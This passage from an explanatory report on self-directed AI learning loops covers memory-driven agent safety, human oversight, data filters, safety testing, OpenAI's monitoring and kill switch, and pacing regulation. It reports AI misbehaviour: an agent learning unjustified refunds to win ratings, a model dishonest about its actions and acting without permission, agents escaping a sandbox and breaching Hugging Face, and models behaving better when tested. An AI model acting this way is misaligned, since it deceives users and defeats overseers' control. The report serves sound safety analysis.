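The notes may have mattered because they were all about completing tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested this explanation with seven models that stored experience only from harmless tasks. In one test, which gave harmful requests to a web-browsing agent, GPT-4o's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 37% to 51%. The rate was only 38% when the researchers replaced the stored experience with equally long general instructions, so the notes' content caused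 the rise, not the length of the prompt. Retrieving more notes at a time made the behaviour worse.

As with self-play, some of the change reflects greater competence. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues examined cases in which stored experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On household tasks, 18% to 39% of these cases, depending on the model, occurred mainly because the stored notes helped the model write its commands in the correct format. Without them, the model had been safe only because its commands did not work.

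An agent can also learn a bad strategy suddenly from its memory. In a customer service simulation by Shao and colleagues, an agent behaved acceptably for about 50 rounds. It then gave a customer an unjustified refund, received a high rating and stored the result. By round 60 it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety score collapsed. A single misleading success was enough to cause this, whereas the decline during self-play took many training steps.

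*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) compared a system trained by reinforcement learning with one that learns through memory while its weights stay fixed. The reinforcement learning system steadily became less safe and less truthful. The memory system's resistance to harmful requests weakened more slowly, but its truthfulness fell more sharply. Developers therefore can't assume that a system is safe because its weights are fixed, or that a test suited to one kind of change will catch the other.

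Simple instructions help to some extent. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its notes as references, not rules, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, with no loss of performance on a small set of software repairs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found that adding examples of refusals to agents' memory reduced unsafe behaviour but also made the agents refuse more harmless requests.

Deleting the notes from a model's prompt fully fixes unwanted behaviour only if the notes are its sole cause. If a loop trains the model on answers it wrote with the notes in its prompt, the model can learn to behave as if they were always there. Developers would then have to correct the model's weights as well.

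## What people can still check when a system directs its own learning

Developers can correct a model's weights only if they notice that something has gone wrong. In ordinary training, they have chances to notice problems when they collect the data, choose the tasks and test the finished model. A self-directed learning loop removes some of these chances, and how many remain depends on how closely people stay involved.

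### Three degrees of human involvement

Suppose the virtual assistant writes practice disputes about parking fines and trains on them every night. Under the closest supervision, a lawyer reads each batch, and the model does not change until the lawyer approves. Under looser supervision, the process runs automatically, but the lawyer checks the results each month and decides whether drivers get the new version. With no supervision, the assistant writes and grades the disputes and trains on them, and the new version goes straight to drivers.

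Chen, Wang and Qu call a system human-in-the-loop if a person reviews each change, and human-on-the-loop if people only audit an automatic process. Nearly all the papers they surveyed study the second kind. They also describe a shift from models criticising their own answers unaided to outside checks, which made the systems less autonomous but more reliable.

Chen, Wang and Qu call a system without human review "closed loop", but such a system can still receive outside information. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's self-play, for example, needs no human approval but continues to get outside information from the Python interpreter. Chen, Wang and Qu expect the greatest risk from systems that no person reviews and that also rewrite their own evaluators. Few of the papers study such systems.

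Having people approve every change works only if they have enough time to review each one. If an assistant writes 2,000 legal disputes a night as training data and a lawyer has eight hours to review them, each dispute gets about 14 seconds. A careful audit of 100 disputes might reveal more.

### What self-directed learning removes

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020), Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman asked whether people could productively and predictably control the creativity of open-ended search, in which a program keeps producing new things, such as tasks or designs, without a final goal. They drew mainly on research into artificial evolution and left their questions open. Restricting the search to familiar results gives up the discoveries that make it worthwhile, but without restrictions the designer can't predict what it will produce. The same conflict affects a proposer,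 which is useful because it sets tasks that nobody wrote.

People can read a fixed dataset before training, but most of a self-directed loop's data does not exist when training starts. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, the solver trained for 100 steps with a batch size of 512. If each batch held 512 questions, reading all 51,200 at one a minute would take more than 850 hours. Even careful reading can miss something. In the subliminal-learning experiments, models passed on preferences through lists of numbers that looked harmless.

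Reading a random sample is quicker and works well for common problems, but it can easily miss rare ones. The chance that a sample of 300 tasks contains no bad ones is about 5% if one task in 100 is bad, but 74% if one in 1,000 is.

People also lose track of what the model has practised. Whoever assembles a dataset knows roughly what it contains and what it lacks, such as examples of refusing harmful requests. When a system proposes its own training tasks, the mix can change from one round to the next. Developers can save the tasks and sort them by subject afterwards, but by then the model has already trained on them. Without a record of the tasks, developers can't easily tell whether a good test score reflects a general skill or practice on very similar questions.

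Test results also go out of date, because each describes one set of weights and the next update changes them. In the run where a data gate began admitting data it should have rejected, a test at step 400 would have looked normal, but accuracy had fallen sharply by step 500.

Finally, people have less time to react. Cursor's five-hour cycle includes a test for lost abilities before each release. If a loop updates a model's weights every five minutes and people take two and a half hours to stop it, the model goes through 30 more updates in that time.

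### Filters on practice tasks

A filter checks each task before training, so it can keep up with the loop. It can reject programs without a stable answer, requests on forbidden subjects and near-copies of earlier tasks. But because it checks tasks one at a time, it can miss a problem with the whole set, such as practice disputes that all come from drivers contesting fines.

Filters also miss some harmful tasks and reject some good ones. Suppose 1% of 50,000 tasks are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but also rejects 2% of the good tasks. It rejects 475 harmful tasks and 990 good ones, and lets 25 harmful ones through. If the rejected good tasks are mostly unusual, the remaining tasks will be less varied. Developers should therefore read some of the rejected tasks as well as the accepted ones. A sudden rise in the rejection rate is also a useful warning that the proposer has changed.

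OpenAI recommended both automatic and human review in the reinforcement learning guidelines it published on 29 September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, AI agents and people would both check the training data, and graders would penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. The graders would not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because training might then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, and people would learn less by reading it.

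### R-Few and a small share of human data

In December 2025, researchers at Tencent and Washington University in St. Louis introduced R-Few, which adds human-written examples to R-Zero's loop throughout training. Before the proposer writes a question, it receives zero to five of these examples, chosen at random. When it receives none, it works much as it does in R-Zero, so it can still write questions about unfamiliar areas.

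The solver then attempts both the human-written questions and the new ones. As in R-Zero, it trains only on questions of medium difficulty, and the human examples get extra weight in its reward. The two take turns, the proposer training for five steps and the solver for ten, until the proposer has completed 50 steps and the solver 100.

The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning for Qwen3 models of two sizes. General-Reasoner trained on the whole human-written collection from which R-Few took its examples.

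| Model | Outside material | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| Absolute Zero | Python interpreter | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | None | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few (1%) | About 2,300 examples | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few (5%) | About 11,600 examples | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| SPICE | A large set of documents | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| General-Reasoner | About 232,000 examples | 54.3 | 56.0 |

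The eight-billion-weight version of R-Few scored slightly higher than General-Reasoner while using a twentieth of the examples, but the smaller version scored 3.6 points lower. SPICE beat R-Few at the smaller size, so documents may serve the same purpose as examples, although the SPICE scores come from a different paper. More than half of the larger R-Few model's three-point lead over R-Zero comes from two of the nine tests, a mathematics competition and a set of graduate-level science questions.

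Training the proposer mattered more here than in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. Without it, the larger model's average fell from 71.0 to 68.0 in mathematics and from 38.9 to 37.4 in general reasoning. Developers also had some control over what the model learned, because they could choose the human examples. Examples usually helped most in their own subject, though mathematics examples helped more widely.

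R-Few is good evidence that a little human data can keep the questions varied, but weaker evidence that the answers stay correct. The solver's most common answer counts as correct for questions the proposer invents, so a mistake the solver repeats can still earn a reward. The solver also trained for only 100 steps, and majority voting can work well for longer than that before it fails. The researchers did not test whether the model became less safe.

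A person reading one example a minute could read all 2,300 in about 38 hours. They would then know what the proposer had to imitate, but would still need to look at the proposer's own output.

### Tests the loop never sees

A held-out test is a set of questions that developers keep from both the proposer and the solver. It can reveal a fall in accuracy that the loop's reward doesn't show, as it did when models learned to give the same answer to every problem. The test will miss the loss of any ability that none of its questions require.

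Developers can also wear out a test by using it to choose between versions of the model. Suppose 20 versions all have a true accuracy of 80%, and each takes a test of 400 questions. Chance gives each score a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02,

or two percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will average about 83.7%, although no version is better than the others. The error is usually smaller in practice, because all the versions answer the same questions. A second test, used only once at the end, avoids the problem.

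### Repeated safety tests

Self-training can weaken refusals gradually, so developers need to repeat safety tests during the run and compare each version with the original model. Suppose the assistant refuses 97% of harmful requests at the start and loses one percentage point each round. An alarm that sounds when the rate falls three points below the previous version's will never go off, even after 20 rounds, when the rate is 77%. If the alarm uses the original model's rate instead, it will go off in the third round.

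In 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without permission. The report does not connect the decline with self-generated data.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that developers measure how often this happens and block a model from proceeding if the rate exceeds a set threshold. The measurement helps people judge how far to trust the other results, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

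### Stopping rules and saved versions

A stopping rule ends training when a chosen measure crosses a limit. The rule based on learnable information gain usually gave a warning before accuracy fell, but it did not measure whether the answers were right. Developers can combine rules, stopping if variety drops, accuracy on held-out questions drops or the model refuses fewer harmful requests. Each extra rule adds a chance of stopping a run that is going well, so someone has to investigate whenever a rule stops training.

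Stopping is much more useful if developers have saved earlier versions of the weights, because they can then find out when a fault began and go back to the last good version. Suppose they have 64 saved versions and the last one fails a safety test. If the fault persists once it appears, they can find the first faulty version in six more tests by repeatedly testing the middle version and discarding the half that cannot contain the first failure.

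Rolling back to an earlier version restores the weights, but the bad version's questions may still be in the training pool, and another model may already have trained on its answers. If developers restart with the same reward and tasks, the fault may return. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it planned to go back to the same base model and do more reinforcement learning. That keeps the benefits of pretraining, but it helps only if the new training removes the cause of the fault.

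### AI-written code and self-generated training data

Published figures on AI building AI mostly cover code, which is easier to check than training data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, although Anthropic warns that this overstates the productivity gain. The essay gives no figure for the share of Claude's training data that Claude writes.

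An engineer can read, test and undo a change to a program. A training example is harder to undo because it changes weights that the model also uses for other things, and deleting the example later does not reverse its effect. When an AI system writes the code that runs a learning loop, changes to that code can also affect the weights. A small bug in a grading program, for instance, could change the reward for every answer that follows.

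Even code has become hard to check at this speed. If engineers produce eight times as much code but spend no more time on review, each line gets an eighth as much review time. Anthropic calls human review a new bottleneck and now has Claude examine every proposed change. The company estimated that this automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service. This second check is useful, but Claude may miss mistakes for the same reasons that another copy of Claude made them.

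The essay also describes Claude-powered agents that studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, so they decided what counted as success. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys.

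### Safeguards during training at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a safety review before each new stage. The company relies most on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is least sure how a model will behave. It trains its leading models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems.

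According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, research jobs in which models act as agents also need an approved safety case, which is an argument with evidence that the work is safe enough. In its September guidelines, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The monitoring system reads the model's internal activity at every token and sends suspicious cases to automated investigators. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

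OpenAI tested its new monitoring system on records from July 2026, when its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitors already knowing what had happened, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of attack would be.

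On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as staff expected, and they were unsure whether it should have. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Most of the delay came after the monitors flagged the problem. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

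OpenAI has since built Control Room, a central system that every research job must check with before a model produces output. Once someone orders a job to stop, the model can keep producing output for it for at most 35 seconds. The company has not published how often it uses the system or how many of the stops were false alarms.

These measures would stop a learning loop quickly, because the loop needs new model output to continue, but they would not undo the updates it had already made. The monitors look mainly for actions such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards. A proposer that writes narrower questions each round, or a judge that gradually comes to prefer threatening letters, does none of these things, so developers would still need the slower tests of accuracy, variety and refusals.

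OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) named AI self-improvement as one of three kinds of capability the company tracked for severe risks. For capabilities at the highest level, Critical, the framework required safeguards during development as well as before release. The self-improvement category concerns how much a model could speed up AI research, so a small model could train entirely on its own questions without coming near the threshold.

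### A wait before a new model helps build the next

In November 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a legal limit on how quickly one model can help create another. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists this limit as one of five principles for legislation. The other four are risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a general power to pace the most advanced AI. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help develop the next generation. A government agency could extend the wait, and safety research would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

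The wait would give people time to study a model before its faults could affect its successor. Part of the concern is that AI already speeds up model development. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment, and delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

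Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that, once AI systems start building their successors, dangerous capabilities might be six generations away. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days in total, while waiting 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

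For self-directed loops, when the wait starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Anthropic's wait starts when a model has finished training. It seems to prevent the new model from writing practice problems for a more capable successor, if that counts as research to improve future models. But a loop can run for hundreds of rounds during a single model's training, and a wait that starts afterwards doesn't slow them.

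Critics also argue that such plans favour the companies already ahead. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that large laboratories with many lawyers would help write the rules and then use them to keep others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes his complaint that Amodei has a plan for aligning AI but none for aligning the officials who would control it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, objected similarly in August to an earlier proposal for testing models before release. He predicted "pure regulatory capture", meaning the industry would come to control its regulator (reprinted in Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026). Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want to leave its design to Anthropic and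 OpenAI.

The objection is stronger against compulsory testing than against the wait. Testing and audits have fixed costs, which a rich company can pay more easily than a new competitor trying to reach the frontier. The proposed law would exempt smaller companies, but a successful one would eventually lose the exemption. The wait mainly affects whichever company has just made a large advance. Amodei says the leading US laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader could lose much of its advantage by waiting 90 days. A regulator could still favour established companies when it decides which models count as "much more capable" or whose wait to extend.

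The rules might also be too weak. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that a law could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game, and notes that evaluators inside the labs have not received the full access the companies promised. Anthropic has said it would probably slow down or pause if other leading developers did the same and everyone could verify it. Verification is difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

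### Rules for systems that keep learning

Existing law deals more directly with systems that continue to learn after release. The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring and education. Under Article 15(4), providers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. They must also take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

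A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification normally requires a new assessment, but a change does not count as substantial if the provider described it in advance and the original assessment and technical documents covered it. A system can therefore keep learning within agreed limits without a new assessment after every update.

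The Act originally applied these requirements to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025, sets later dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices through predetermined change control plans. Congress authorised these plans in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance on their use for AI in December 2024. A plan describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, sets out how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan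 may need one.

Under both regulatory systems, regulators approve the method of updating as well as the current model, which gets around the problem that a test goes out of date with the next update. This works best when people can describe future changes in advance, so it suits monthly retraining on hospital records better than a proposer designed to invent tasks that nobody expected. Neither Article 15(4) nor Article 43(4) was written for self-play that ends before a product goes on sale, though a high-risk product must still pass its first assessment.

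### A medical model that retrains itself

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model sounds an alarm when it estimates a patient's risk at 15% or more, and it retrains each month on the latest patient records. Its alarms change what happens to the patients in those records, although it does not write the records itself.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who share a warning sign, 200 would develop sepsis without early treatment, a risk of 20%. The model raises the alarm, and doctors treat all 1,000 early, which prevents half of the cases, so the records show only 100. If the model retrains on these records without accounting for the treatment, it estimates the risk at 10%, which is below its alarm threshold, and stops raising the alarm. The next 1,000 such patients get no early treatment, and 200 develop sepsis. Retraining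 on their records would bring the alarm back, but only after 100 people had developed sepsis that early treatment might have prevented.

Article 15(4) covers this kind of feedback loop. The developer could record who received early treatment and use the records to estimate what would have happened without the treatment. The estimate depends on assumptions about how well the treatment works, so the developer also needs a separate check.

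The hospital could test each retrained version on records from before it installed the alarm. Suppose these cover 2,000 patients, of whom 200 developed sepsis. The plan that regulators approved lets the hospital use a monthly retrained version only if it detects at least 170 of the 200 cases and gives no more than 180 false alarms among the other 1,800 patients. The original model detects 176 cases. A version trained on the uncorrected records detects only 158, so the hospital keeps the original. A version trained with the treatment information detects 174 and gives 160 false alarms, so the hospital can use it.

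With 200 cases, the standard error of the detection rate is about 2.4 percentage points, so the difference between 176 and 174 detections could easily be chance. But if detections fall to 172 and 170 in later months, each version will still pass even though the model may be getting worse. The plan should therefore require an investigation when results keep falling, even if they stay above the limit.

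Extending the model from adults to newborn babies would give the device a new use, so the provider would probably need a new conformity assessment in the EU and a new application to the FDA, unless the original documents described that change.

The old records will also become less useful as treatments and patients change. To keep the test current, doctors could assess a random group of patients each month before seeing the model's prediction. The alarm would still work normally for everyone. These assessments take time from the doctors the model was meant to help, but they give the hospital evidence not already influenced by the model's alarms.
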